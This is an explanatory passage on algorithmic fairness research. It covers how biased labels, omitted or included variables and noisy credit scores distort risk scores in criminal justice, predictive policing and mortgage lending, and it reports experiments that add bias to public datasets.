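A clean record is better evidence of good behaviour where police catch more offenders. People with clean records in the heavily policed neighbourhood are therefore less likely to commit a crime in year two than those in the other neighbourhood, but more likely to be arrested. A model that uses neighbourhood as an input wrongly ranks them as the greater risk.

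Zanger-Tishler and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation where arrests depended on both behaviour and neighbourhood. Leaving out neighbourhood improved predictions of behaviour when neighbourhood had only a weak real effect on behaviour. When that effect was strong enough, the model did better with neighbourhood included, as the usual advice suggests.

They then used 25,918 real felony arrests from a large American county, made between 2013 and 2019. One model predicted new arrests from age and the number of past arrests. The other also knew whether the arrest took place in a police district with a disproportionate number of arrests. Since nobody knows who really reoffended, the researchers simulated it with this formula:

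probability of reoffending = logit⁻¹(−1 − age/100 + past arrests/2 + ρ × heavily policed area)

The function logit⁻¹ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The researchers chose the value of ρ, the effect of the area among people of the same age with the same number of past arrests. The simpler model predicted crime better when ρ was negative, and the larger model did so when ρ was positive and large enough.

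This part of the study uses real arrests, but a court can't use it to decide whether to include neighbourhood in its model. The answer depends on how neighbourhood relates to crime, and the researchers had to assume that number. A court can calculate how neighbourhood relates to arrests from its own files, but for crime it would need another source, such as surveys in which people report their own offences. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues had a better check in medicine, where spending is used as a proxy for illness. A model without past costs and demographic details found more patients with at least three chronic diseases than one that used all the data.

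If someone knows how many offences police miss, correcting the predictions is better than leaving out the neighbourhood. Dividing the predicted arrest rates of 5.4% and 9.5% by the detection rates of 30% and 60% recovers the true risks of 18.1% and 15.9%. The correction needs the neighbourhood as an input, even though including it harms an uncorrected model. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (2024) also uses the arrest example to argue for a statistical correction. But any correction is a guess without outside evidence on detection rates.

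*Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, published in 2026, points out that the 2023 result did not include a practical method for choosing which features to drop. It proposes keeping only features that experts consider relevant, which worked well for university admissions. This approach is harder to apply in court because the most obviously relevant feature, the criminal record, also depends on police decisions. Bao and colleagues quote a former public defender in New Orleans who saw three past arrests as a bad sign in a White man but as almost meaningless in a Black man, because police arrested Black men for trivial things.

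A model given a defendant's race could in principle discount those arrests, just as it could correct an oximeter reading, but only if it is trained on a reliable label for reoffending. If police keep arresting Black men for trivial things, the old arrests will predict new ones, and the model won't learn to discount them.

### How a judge's prejudice can favour its victims in the data

*Bias In, Bias Out* (Rambachan and Roth, 2019) shows that selective labels can have the opposite effect to the one its title describes. People often use that phrase to summarise the problem of biased data. The paper's main example is a police search, but the argument is easier to follow with a judge.

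Suppose Black and White defendants have identical files, and each group has an average reoffending rate of 20%. Half of each group make a good impression in court and have a 10% risk, while the other half make a bad impression and have a 30% risk. The judge sees this difference, but nobody records it. A prejudiced judge releases all the White defendants but only those Black defendants who make a good impression. Of the people released, 20% of the White defendants and 10% of the Black defendants reoffend. A model trained on these outcomes would estimate that Black defendants are half as risky as White defendants, although the groups are equally risky. A court that used the model instead of the judge would favour the group that the judge had treated more harshly.

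In Rambachan and Roth's version, police search people who seem likely to be carrying something illegal, such as drugs, but search Black people on weaker suspicion. Searches of Black people therefore find something less often, so a model trained on the results of these searches predicts that Black people are less likely to be carrying anything. The more prejudiced the police are, the lower the model's predictions for Black people. Rambachan and Roth call this bias reversal.

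The result depends on several conditions:

- Outcomes exist only for people who received a certain decision, and the model learns from those people alone.
- The decision-maker holds one group to a different standard but otherwise judges risk sensibly.
- The decision-maker uses information about risk that is missing from the data.
- The recorded outcome is accurate.
- The model knows each person's group or can infer it from other features. Otherwise the effect can go either way.

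Changing the label is enough to make a model reproduce police prejudice. This happens when the model is trained to predict whom police will search. It also happens when the training data labels everyone they didn't search as carrying no contraband, because searching Black people more often then produces more recorded finds among them.

Rambachan and Roth tested this with records from New York's stop-and-frisk programme, which produced more than 4 million stops and 350,000 searches between 2008 and 2013. They deleted some searches to simulate different degrees of police prejudice and hid the officers' stated reasons for each stop from the model. As the simulated prejudice increased, fewer Black people fell in the riskier half of the model's predictions. When the model predicted searches instead, more Black people fell in that half as prejudice increased. The experiment confirms that the mechanism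 works on realistic data, but because the researchers simulated the prejudice, it doesn't show how strong the effect is in a real police force.

The argument also has limited application to court scores, because a new arrest is not an accurate record of a new crime. In the example of the prejudiced judge, 10% of released Black defendants and 20% of released White defendants reoffend. If police catch 60% of the Black reoffenders but only 30% of the White ones, 6% of each group's released defendants are arrested again (10% × 60% and 20% × 30%). The judge's prejudice and the police's then cancel out, and the model treats the groups equally.

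Fixing only one of these problems would create a gap between the predictions for Black and White defendants. If crime records were accurate but releases were still selective, the model would predict a reoffending rate of 10% for Black defendants and 20% for White defendants. If outcomes were known for all defendants but policing stayed the same, it would predict 12% for Black defendants and 6% for White defendants. Before the reform, an audit based on the court's own records would find nothing wrong.

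### Patrols that create their own evidence

Police forces also use past records to predict where crimes will happen and send patrols there. Suppose two neighbourhoods each have 100 offences a month, of which police record 60 with a patrol and 30 without one. The software sends the only patrol to whichever neighbourhood has more crimes on record. If one neighbourhood starts with one more recorded crime than the other, it gets the patrol every month. After a year it has about 720 recorded crimes and the other has 360. The forecast seems to come true every month, although both neighbourhoods have the same number of offences.

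In *To Predict and Serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac ran a published crime-forecasting algorithm on drug-crime records from Oakland, California, and compared the result with estimates of drug use based on a national health survey. The estimates showed drug use across most of the city, but the algorithm would have concentrated patrols in a few mostly non-white, poorer areas. When they simulated police recording 20% more crimes wherever they patrolled, the algorithm assigned an increasingly high likelihood of crime to those same areas.

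Drug crimes are close to a worst case for this feedback, because police mostly find them by looking. Victims report burglaries whether or not a patrol is nearby, so forecasts based on those reports should be less prone to it. Those forecasts could still be inaccurate if people in some neighbourhoods distrust the police and report less, and would then direct patrols away from crimes that residents want solved.

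### Use in courts and policing

A better score would not guarantee fairer decisions. Bao and colleagues report that the predicted chance of a new arrest for "high-risk" defendants ranged from 10% to 42% across American risk scores, so the same label can cover people with very different predicted risks. Judges in most places can also ignore the score, and some research suggests that they do so more often for Black defendants. In 2021 Bao and colleagues found little conclusive evidence on the long-term effects of risk scores on imprisonment, crime or racial disparities.

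Since February 2025 the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that predict whether someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. It still allows software that helps people assess a suspect using verifiable facts linked to a crime. The ban covers predictions about individuals, so forecasts of where crime will happen generally remain legal. The Act does not apply in Britain, where Amnesty International reported in February 2025 that almost three quarters of police forces had used some form of crime prediction, most of them to forecast where crime would happen.

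## Mortgage lending and the credit scores missing from public data

A missing variable can distort a test for discrimination as easily as it can distort a model. American lenders refused 18% of Black mortgage applicants and 8% of White ones in 2018 and 2019. Public records show a gap like this but leave out credit scores, which lenders rely on and which are lower on average for Black applicants. An analysis of those records can therefore attribute part of the effect of credit scores to race, much as the pneumonia model attributed the effect of intensive care to asthma.

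### The Markup's analysis of public records

The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act of 1975 requires most lenders to report the applications they receive. *How We Investigated Racial Disparities in Federal Mortgage Data* (Martinez, 2021) describes how The Markup, an American newsroom, analysed the 2019 records, which cover more than 17 million applications. The records include each applicant's race, sex, age and income, the loan size, the property's census tract and the lender's decision.

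Lenders had dismissed earlier studies of these records for lacking three important variables. Starting with the 2018 data, the government has published two of them, the debt-to-income ratio (the share of monthly income that goes on debt payments) and the loan-to-value ratio (the share of the home's value that the applicant borrows). Lenders also report the third, the credit score, but the government withholds it to protect applicants' privacy.

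The Markup ran a regression on 2.4 million applications for conventional home-purchase loans, which the government does not insure. The 17 variables included race, income, the debt-to-income and loan-to-value ratios, the property's value, the type of lender and the racial make-up of the neighbourhood. With the other variables held constant, the odds of refusal were 1.8 times as high for Black applicants as for White applicants, 1.7 times as high for Native American applicants, 1.5 times for Asian and Pacific Islander applicants and 1.4 times for Latino applicants.

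Income did not explain the gap either. In three of four debt-to-income bands, lenders approved a smaller share of Black applicants who earned at least $100,000 than of White applicants who earned less than that.

Industry groups objected to the missing credit scores and to the exclusion of government-backed loans. The Mortgage Bankers Association said that regulators do not consider these records enough to judge whether a lender is fair. The Markup replied that it could not include scores that the government withholds. CBS News noted that the Federal Reserve and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau also study conventional and government-backed loans separately.

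Fairway, one of seven lenders with especially wide gaps, said its own analysis controlled for credit and found no significant difference. Lenders can run this check because they have applicants' credit scores, but outsiders can't verify the result.

The objection about credit scores is serious. Among applicants for conventional loans within the size limits of the main government-related programmes, the median score was 724 for Black applicants and about 35 points higher for White applicants. Leaving out the scores should therefore make the effect of race look larger than it is, but the public data cannot show by how much.

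### Adding the credit scores

In *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, the Federal Reserve economists Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024) used the confidential version of the records to study nearly 9 million applications from 2018 and 2019. The applications were for 30-year fixed-rate loans, including refinancing and government-backed loans. The economists had the credit scores and the recommendations of automated underwriting systems, which are programs, such as Fannie Mae's Desktop Underwriter, that check an application against a loan programme's rules and estimate its risk. The programs do not use race or neighbourhood, and lenders can overrule them.

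The table shows how the gap between Black and White refusal rates shrank as the economists held more factors equal. The last row covers only applications that went through one of the three main automated systems.

| Factors held equal | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | 11.6 |
| Income, loan amount, co-applicant, county and month | 8.4 |
| Also credit score | 5.0 |
| Also debt-to-income and loan-to-value ratios | 3.2 |
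| Also the lender | 2.7 |
| Also the automated recommendation | 2.0 |

Adding credit scores produced the largest single drop, but the size of each drop depends on the order in which the controls are added. People with low scores often have high debts too, so the drop from credit scores would probably have been smaller if the two ratios had been added first. No row matches The Markup's controls, which included the ratios but not the scores.

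The closest comparison is for home-purchase loans that meet Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's standards. Lenders refused about 5% of these applications, and the remaining gap between Black and White applicants was 1.5 percentage points. If lenders refuse 5% of White applicants, that gap means they refuse 6.5% of similar Black applicants. The Markup's odds ratio of 1.8 would imply 8.7%. The samples differ in other ways, but the comparison suggests that missing credit information accounts for a large part of The Markup's result. Even so, the refusal rate for Black applicants would be almost a third higher than for similar White applicants.

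### What could explain the last two points

Even the confidential records leave out some things that lenders see, such as an applicant's savings. Bhutta and colleagues used the automated systems' recommendations to look for racial differences in this missing information. With every recorded factor held equal, the systems were still 1.5 percentage points less likely to recommend approving Black applicants. The systems aren't given applicants' race, so the difference must come from other information in the applications.

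The economists also compared the 100 largest lenders, measuring strictness by how often each lender refused White applicants with given characteristics. The unexplained Black–White gap was 3.8 points among the strictest third of lenders and 0.7 among the most lenient third. The strict lenders' applicants did not look riskier, and stricter lenders had fewer late payments on government-backed loans. Bhutta and colleagues conclude that tougher standards on unrecorded risks explain at least part of the gap, so the 2-point gap overstates how much lenders treat equally risky applicants differently because of race. The 2025 version in the *Journal of Finance* reaches the same conclusion.

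This is good evidence that unrecorded risks matter, but the differences between lenders could have another explanation. A strict lender has more borderline applications, so its staff have more chances to be more lenient with White applicants than with others.

The unrecorded risks explain less of the gap in refusals for other groups. The automated systems treated Hispanic and Asian applicants almost the same as similar White applicants, yet lenders refused them about 1 percentage point more often. Lenders often cited incomplete applications or information they could not verify. Poorer service could cause such problems. In a survey of people who got a mortgage, Black borrowers were almost 10 percentage points more likely than similar White borrowers to have had to redo paperwork because of processing delays, and Hispanic borrowers were about 3 points more likely.

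Studies disagree about whether automation helps minority applicants. *Minority Borrowers Pay More, Even under Algorithmic Lending*, a National Bureau of Economic Research summary, reports that in-person lenders rejected minority applicants about 6% more often than comparable applicants, while algorithmic lenders showed no difference. Bhutta and colleagues object that the underlying research did not control for credit scores. When they included scores, they found that the rejection gap for Black applicants was 1.9 points larger at online fintech lenders than elsewhere. That result does not fit the idea that prejudiced loan officers cause most of the remaining gap.

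### Controlling for too much

Adding variables shrank the mortgage gap, but a smaller gap is not always more accurate. Suppose a bank's applicants are all equally likely to repay, but it approves 90% of those who already have a savings account there and 50% of those who don't. If 80% of White applicants and 40% of Black applicants have an account, the bank approves 82% of White applicants and 66% of Black applicants.

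A regression that controls for the account finds no racial gap, because the bank treats account holders of both races alike. This correctly shows that the bank does not use race, but it also hides a pointless rule that puts Black applicants at a 16-percentage-point disadvantage. *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2019) calls this error included-variable bias, a term taken from the legal scholar Ian Ayres.

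Ayres's example was *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* The company required a high school diploma for promotion, which excluded many Black employees. In 1971 the US Supreme Court found that the requirement had little to do with job performance and was therefore illegal. Controlling for diplomas would have hidden the harm at issue. Controlling for neighbourhood would similarly hide redlining, the practice of denying loans to people in minority areas.

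American law distinguishes disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of their race, from disparate impact, which means applying a neutral rule that harms one group without good reason. Bhutta and colleagues measure only disparate treatment. To look for redlining, they compared applicants within the same census tract, and the Black–White gap fell only slightly, from 2.7 to 2.3 points. That makes redlining an unlikely explanation for most of the gap, but other rules could still have a disparate impact. Bhutta and colleagues also question whether lenders need stricter standards than the automated systems when the government carries most of the risk.

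### Comparing people at equal risk

Leaving out a relevant factor can create a false gap, and including an irrelevant one can hide a real gap. Jung and colleagues propose risk-adjusted regression, which uses each factor only as far as it predicts the outcome that matters. A lender would apply it as follows.

1. Estimate each applicant's risk of default if they received a loan, using everything known about them, including race. The model learns from past loans, because nobody sees whether refused applicants would have repaid.
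2. Compare approval rates between groups at the same estimated risk, without controlling for anything else.
3. Suppose that lenders also saw some factor missing from the data. Choose how common it is in each group and how strongly it affects both approval and default. Then repeat the comparison over a plausible range of these values to see whether the gap could disappear.

The second step fits this equation:

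**P(approval) = logit⁻¹(θ + g(risk))**

θ is zero for the comparison group and, for the other group, measures the difference in the log-odds of approval at equal risk. The function g allows approval to fall with risk in a straight line, in steps or along a curve. In the savings-account example, all applicants have the same risk, so the method would show the full 16-point gap.

Jung and colleagues tested the method on police searches rather than loans. They used data on 2.2 million pedestrian stops in New York between 2008 and 2011, and the outcome was whether a frisk found a weapon. Before any adjustment, the odds that officers frisked a Black or Hispanic pedestrian were about 1.7 times those for a White pedestrian. Controlling for every recorded factor cut the ratio to about 1.2. Comparing people with the same estimated chance of carrying a weapon gave a ratio of about 2.

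The full set of controls made the gap look small because some of them, such as "furtive movements", were related to race but predicted weapons poorly. For the third step, Jung and colleagues assumed that an unrecorded factor could triple both the odds of a frisk and the odds of finding a weapon. Black and Hispanic pedestrians were still frisked more often at equal risk. The researchers chose the limit of three by hiding 20 variables from artificial data with a known answer and checking that the resulting range contained that answer.

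The Markup could not have used this method, because the mortgage records do not show who repaid. A bank could use it on its own loans, but only if its default records are accurate. If clerks are stricter with women about late payments, the second step will compare women with men who are actually riskier than they are, and the third step will not correct this because it tests only for a missing factor.

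A simpler test compares how often approved borrowers from each group repay. If minority borrowers repay more often, lenders may be holding them to a higher standard. Jung and colleagues show how this test can fail. Suppose each White applicant has either a 95% or a 50% chance of repaying, each Black applicant has either a 99% or a 50% chance, and the bank approves everyone above 90%. Black borrowers then repay more often, although the bank uses the same cutoff for everyone.

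The test works better for borrowers who were only just approved. To identify them, Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, used regulators' regular examinations of whether banks lend enough in poorer areas. Banks approve more loans shortly before an examination, and the default rate on the extra loans shows how risky borderline borrowers are. That rate was 6.9% for minority borrowers and 6.3% for others, so there is no sign that minorities were held to a higher standard. The estimates are for refinancing in low- and moderate-income areas and may not hold for all mortgages.

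### Credit scores that predict less well for some groups

All these comparisons treat the credit score as a fixed fact about the applicant. If scores are less accurate for one group, lenders can treat everyone with the same score alike and still refuse more good borrowers from that group. The 2-point gap that remained in Bhutta and colleagues' analysis would not include this harm, because they controlled for the score.

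Blattner and Nelson tested VantageScore 3.0, a widely used credit score, with credit reports from a panel of 50 million people. For applicants without a mortgage, they checked whether the person fell at least 90 days behind on other debts, such as car loans or credit cards, within two years. The score's AUC, which measures how well it ranks people by risk, was 7% lower for minority applicants than for others and 9% lower for the poorest quarter of applicants than for the rest. The researchers inferred minority status from names and addresses, so some people are in the wrong group.

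Too few minority applicants in the training data could have caused this, as probably happened with face analysis. Blattner and Nelson checked by building their own models from the records of 364,979 applicants. Giving the groups equal weight or training a separate model for each group made almost no difference.

Some people's credit files contained too little data. For people with only one or two credit accounts on file, the score's AUC was 0.72, compared with 0.85 for people with 10 to 14. Minority applicants were about twice as likely as others to have only one or two accounts, and about twice as likely to have a serious past default, which makes later defaults harder to predict. Differences like these explained about half of the accuracy gap between the two groups.

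Most of the other half came from people with no past default. Blattner and Nelson suggest that some of these people's lenders don't report missed payments to the main credit bureaus, or that less stable incomes make a first default harder to predict. If incomes are the reason, a longer credit history would not fully solve the problem.

### How random noise lowers approvals

A noisy score is too high for some people and too low for others, so it might seem to do no harm on average. But a sensible lender gives less weight to a score it trusts less and relies more on what is typical of similar applicants:

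**estimate = w × score + (1 − w) × average**

The weight w is V / (V + N), where V is the variance of people's true creditworthiness and N is the variance of the noise. In an invented example, two groups have the same distribution of true creditworthiness, with an average of 50 and a variance of 100. The noise has a variance of 25 in one group and 100 in the other. Both true creditworthiness and the noise follow bell curves.

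| | Precise scores | Noisy scores |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the score | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Estimate for a person who scores 60 | 58 | 55 |
| Approved with a cutoff of 57 | 22% | 16% |
| Approved with a cutoff of 43 | 78% | 84% |

With the higher cutoff, applicants must stand out from the average to get a loan, and noisy scores make that harder to show. The lower cutoff helps applicants with noisy scores as a group, because the lender assumes the weak ones are closer to average than they are. This can happen even if the lender does not know anyone's race, because it can see which credit files are short.

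Blattner and Nelson's data resemble the first case. The researchers estimate that lenders approved about 35% of minority applicants and more than 50% of others. These rates are much lower than those in the mortgage records because the researchers counted people as not approved if a mortgage lender had checked their credit but they had no new mortgage within nine months. That includes people who gave up before a lender made a decision.

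In a model of the mortgage market, the noise in minority applicants' credit scores had a standard deviation 2.2 times that of other applicants. Making the scores equally precise would raise the minority approval rate by 8 percentage points and close about half the gap in approval rates. Nearly half of that gain would come from approving creditworthy applicants whom lenders had refused. The model assumes normal distributions and perfect competition between lenders, so the 8-point figure is a rough estimate.

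For low-income applicants, equal precision would raise approvals by only 0.8 points. Better scores would also expose some weak applicants whom lenders currently approve by mistake. Blattner and Nelson write in their summary that equal precision can roughly halve the disparities for "disadvantaged groups", but the disparity in approval rates would shrink that much only for minorities.

### Wealth, refused applicants and rent

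Better credit scores would not remove the effects of past exclusion. From the 1930s, the federal government encouraged lenders to refuse mortgages in neighbourhoods with many Black residents or immigrants, and it did not outlaw this practice, known as redlining, until 1968. Families who could not buy homes had less wealth to pass on. In Bhutta and colleagues' data, Black applicants sought to borrow an average of 91% of the home's value, and White applicants 83%. These figures are accurate, and a smaller deposit leaves the lender with more to lose. This is historical bias, and remedying it requires changes outside the credit score, such as help with deposits or a decision to accept more risk.

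Lenders also can't observe whether the applicants they refuse would have repaid, a problem called selective labels. Refusals keep those applicants' credit files short, which makes their next scores less reliable. Blattner and Nelson partly make up for the missing outcomes by using car loans and credit cards, since more than 90% of applicants had some other loan, but this does not give a refused applicant a mortgage history.

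Many people pay rent on time for years without building a credit record. A lender that ignores rent omits a relevant variable, and this probably matters most for people with few other accounts. Bhutta and colleagues note that Desktop Underwriter did not consider rent payments during their study period but has since started to. The system also assesses an applicant's cash flow, but only if no borrower on the application has a credit score, so this does not help people whose scores are based on very little credit history.

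The evidence that extra data would narrow the gap is weak. Blattner and Nelson added records of payday loans, which are small, expensive loans that the main credit bureaus usually don't cover, but the difference in the models' accuracy for minority and low-income applicants didn't shrink. They cite earlier research showing that people who use payday loans are often behind on ordinary debts too, so the new records may have added little. Rent records could be more useful because they can show that people who have hardly borrowed pay reliably, but the payday result is a reason to test this before relying on it. Fully equal precision would produce the 8-point gain, and rent records alone would probably produce less.

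### What US law lets lenders use

The Fair Housing Act bans disparate treatment in mortgage lending, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act bars credit-scoring models from using race. Bhutta and colleagues add that automated underwriting systems may not use neighbourhood as a substitute for race, and that a federal agency reviews Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's systems every quarter.

A neutral rule with a disparate impact can also be illegal in housing, but a lender can defend it as a business necessity if it reduces defaults. Credit scores are easy to defend this way because they predict default, even when they are noisier for one group. An April 2025 executive order directed federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules.

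Leaving race out of the model seems to reduce accuracy very little here. A model that includes a patient's race can partly correct misleading oximeter readings, but Blattner and Nelson's separate models for minority applicants predicted default hardly any better than a shared one. The same patterns predicted default in both groups, and an applicant's race could not supply the information missing from a short credit file.

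## Seven public datasets with biases added on purpose

The mortgage economists worked with data that already contained several biases, so they had to infer how much each one contributed. An experimenter can instead take a real dataset, add a known amount of bias and measure what changes. In *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies* (2025), Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues did this with five tabular datasets and two collections of medical images. Randomly removing members of a disadvantaged group usually did little harm, but changing the group's favourable labels to unfavourable ones often did a lot.

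### The experiment

Fairness researchers have long favoured three of the tabular datasets. Adult records whether Americans earned more than $50,000, ProPublica's COMPAS data records whether defendants avoided a new arrest, and German Credit records whether borrowers were good risks. Folktables, drawn from American census surveys, records whether people have a job. The Crime dataset records whether American communities have little violent crime. The two image datasets contain chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health and photographs of skin conditions. Their favourable label is a disease or a tumour, because a diagnosis leads to treatment.

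The researchers set aside part of each dataset for testing and altered only the rest. They removed a random share of the disadvantaged group, or changed a share of its favourable labels to unfavourable. They then trained logistic regressions on the tabular data and neural networks on the images, without giving any model group membership as an input. Each result below is the advantaged group's true positive rate minus the disadvantaged group's, averaged over ten runs, so 0.08 means a gap of 8 percentage points.

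| Data and disadvantaged group | Unaltered | 80% of group removed | Whole group removed | 20% of labels flipped | 80% of labels flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, women | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.52 |
| Adult, unmarried people | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.62 |
| COMPAS, Black defendants | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Crime, non-White communities | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.62 |
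| Folktables, non-White people | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| German Credit, people aged 25 or under | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| Chest X-rays, women | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.40 |
| Skin photographs, dark skin | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.21 |

Flipping 20% of women's favourable labels in Adult did as much damage as removing every woman. Flipping 20% of labels also produced statistically significant increases for unmarried people, the X-rays and the skin photographs, but the increases for Crime and German Credit were not statistically significant. German Credit covers only 1,000 borrowers, so each test set held about 11 young people who were good risks, and a changed prediction for one of them could move the group's true positive rate by 9 percentage points.

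Removing people produced significant changes only in Adult and the X-rays, and one of those changes narrowed the gap. About 45% of married people in Adult earned more than $50,000, compared with 7% of unmarried people. A model trained only on married people probably predicted higher incomes for everyone, so it correctly identified more of the unmarried high earners. It may also have misclassified more low earners as high earners, which the true positive rate doesn't measure.

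### Why flipped labels do more harm when features reveal the group

The models never saw group membership, so they could penalise women only by recognising them from other features. Suppose someone flips a share f of a group's favourable labels at random. For a person with features x, the best prediction of the altered label is:

**P(recorded favourable | x) = P(truly favourable | x) × (1 − f × P(in the group | x, truly favourable))**

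Suppose a woman in Adult has a 60% chance of earning more than $50,000, and f is 20%. If her features show that she is a woman, the model learns 60% × 0.8 = 48%, which puts her below a 50% cutoff. If her features reveal nothing about her sex, the last probability is women's share of high earners, about 15%, so the model learns 60% × 0.97, or about 58%, and still classifies her correctly.

If f rises to 80%, the model gives no prediction above 20% to anyone it can identify as a woman. In the experiment, women's true positive rate in Adult fell from 53% to 7%, while men's barely changed. Women are easy to identify in Adult, partly because the dataset records whether someone is a husband or a wife.

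Ceccon and colleagues trained a second model to predict the group from the other features, to measure how well those features reveal it. The AUC was at least 0.93 for both Adult groups, Crime and the X-rays, which had the four largest gaps when all the group's favourable labels were flipped. It was 0.69 for COMPAS and 0.68 for Folktables, where the gap never changed significantly. These datasets differ in many other ways, so the comparison alone is weak evidence. But the researchers also removed the most revealing features from Adult and Folktables one at a time, and flipping labels then widened the gap less.

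The steady gap for COMPAS is misleading because the true positive rate fell sharply for both groups. When 80% of Black defendants' favourable labels were flipped, it fell from 68% to 11% for Black defendants and from 85% to 33% for White defendants. The model could not separate the group with wrong labels from the other, so it made fewer favourable predictions for both. The same happened in Folktables, but the effect was much smaller because the non-White group was only 11% of the data.

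This is also why blinding failed here, although it had worked against label bias in the simulated loan data, where no feature revealed a person's sex.

### Leaving the group out altogether

If a group's labels are bad enough, a model might do better without that group's data. Ceccon and colleagues compared leaving out the disadvantaged group with including it when 20% of its favourable labels were wrong. A negative number means leaving the group out gave a smaller gap.

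| Data and group | Change in gap from leaving the group out | Variation between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Adult, unmarried people | −0.13 | 0.06 |
| Crime | −0.11 | 0.17 |
| German Credit | −0.09 | 0.17 |
| Skin photographs | −0.05 | 0.08 |
| Adult, women | −0.01 | 0.08 |
| Folktables | −0.01 | 0.06 |
| COMPAS | +0.02 | 0.04 |
| Chest X-rays | +0.03 | 0.03 |

Six of the eight results favour leaving the group out, but only the one for unmarried people clearly exceeds the variation between runs. That is also the case where leaving the group out narrowed the gap even with correct labels. Averaging ten runs reduces the noise, but the runs reuse the same records, so they are not independent tests.

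Even the direction of the smallest differences is doubtful. Flipping labels can't matter once the whole group has been removed, so subtracting the gaps in the first table should give the same differences. For COMPAS and the X-rays, it gives −0.05 and −0.03 instead. The evidence suggests that adding people with biased labels often brings no measurable benefit, but it doesn't show that developers should exclude them.

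### Is under-representation overemphasised?

Ceccon and colleagues conclude that researchers and policymakers overemphasise under-representation in training data. They warn against using this conclusion as an excuse to neglect inclusion, and suggest using scarce data from disadvantaged groups mainly for testing. The results support their conclusion when groups are under-represented at random in tabular data like these, but the claim is too broad given several features of the experiment.

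The datasets were often large enough to leave sufficient examples after many were removed. Removing 80% of the women from Adult's training data still left about 2,500. A logistic regression has only one weight for each input, so it needs far fewer examples than an image model. Adding more women also helps little if much the same rule holds for both sexes, as in the simulated loan data. Random forests, which are more flexible, gave similar results until all the women were removed, when the gap reached 0.30.

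The image results give some support to the usual concern. Ceccon and colleagues also compared the groups' balanced accuracy, which averages the true positive rate with the share of unfavourable cases the model gets right. Removing the whole disadvantaged group moved the gap between groups from −0.01 to 0.02 for the X-rays and from −0.01 to 0.03 for the skin photographs. Both changes were significant and went against the disadvantaged group. The effects are small, and the skin result was just as large after removing only 20% of the dark-skinned patients, so it may be partly due to unstable training.

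In face analysis, better data seems to have mattered more. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) note that IBM reported a tenfold drop in errors on darker-skinned women after collecting a more diverse set of faces and retraining its model. They argue that in recognition tasks, unlike most tabular ones, the picture contains the answer, so enough data can push errors towards zero for every group. A person's age, education and job do not determine their income, so some errors will remain however many people are in the data.

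The comparison between removing people and flipping labels is also uneven, because random removal takes away high-earning and low-earning women alike, while every flipped label counts against women. Removing mostly high-earning women can do much the same damage as flipping labels. Suppose 80% of high-earning women were missing. Among recognisable women with a 60% chance of a high income, the data would then hold 12 high earners for every 40 low earners. A model would estimate their chance of a high income at 12/52, or 23%, and reject them all.

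Sharma, Deshpande and Ratn (2023), in *On Comparing Fair Classifiers under Data Bias*, removed favourable and unfavourable cases separately. They tried 100 combinations and ten levels of label flipping on each dataset, and tested the models on unaltered data. Many methods designed to make models fairer became both unfair and inaccurate as the bias grew. Plain logistic regression stayed fairly stable and was often fairer than those methods.

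That seems to conflict with the large effects of label flipping in Adult. This may be partly because Sharma and colleagues' main results are for COMPAS, where the gap measured by Ceccon and colleagues also hardly changed. Sharma and colleagues' main measure also averages the gap in true positive rates with the gap in false positive rates, which reduces the effect of a change in only one of them.

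A few fairness methods did hold up, including reweighing. This method gives more weight to combinations of group and label that are rarer than expected, such as high-earning women. A developer who suspects skewed data but can't correct it has some reason to try reweighing first.

### What "unaltered" leaves in place

Ceccon and colleagues call their test data unbiased only in the sense that it is a random sample of the original dataset. The COMPAS test labels still record arrests. The X-ray labels come from software that read radiologists' reports, so a disease that a radiologist missed counts as absent.

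Suppose radiologists had already missed a quarter of the disease in women. Flipping 20% of the remaining positive labels would bring the total missed to 40%, since 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6. The test would detect only the flipped labels and would count as healthy the women whom radiologists had missed. The experiment measures the effect of added bias, and the gaps in the unaltered column could be smaller or larger than the true gaps.

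Even an "unaltered" dataset can be poorly documented. Adult has 14 features for each of 48,842 people, but its documentation says only that it came from a 1994 census database. Ding and colleagues matched its columns to the original records and traced it to a supplement of the Current Population Survey, a monthly survey of about 60,000 American households. They counted more than 300 algorithmic fairness papers that had used it. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) still describes Adult, COMPAS and German Credit as the field's de facto benchmarks.

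Much of the problem with Adult comes from its $50,000 threshold. The median income in 1994 was $26,000, and $50,000 was at the 76th percentile for the whole population, the 88th for Black people and the 89th for women. A logistic regression on Adult has an accuracy of 85% overall, 91.4% for Black people and 92.7% for women, so its accuracy is highest for the groups that earn least. But a model that predicted that no woman earned more than $50,000 would also be correct for 89% of women, while misclassifying every woman who did.

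Ding and colleagues rebuilt the Adult dataset with exact incomes and moved the income threshold. Equalising selection rates or true positive rates reduced accuracy much more when the threshold was near $25,000 than when it was near $50,000. A paper that reports a fairness method with little loss of accuracy on Adult may therefore have got that result because of a cutoff chosen in the 1990s.

The Adult dataset records that 31% of men and 11% of women earned more than $50,000. If people answered the survey accurately, that difference is historical bias to the extent that its causes were unjust. That extent can't be determined from the data, which includes education, occupation and weekly hours but not work experience, career breaks or where in the country people lived. A gap between men and women with the same recorded features could reflect unequal pay, differences in the missing features,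 or both. It is also unclear what harm a wrong prediction would do, because predicting who earns more than $50,000 is not a decision about anyone.

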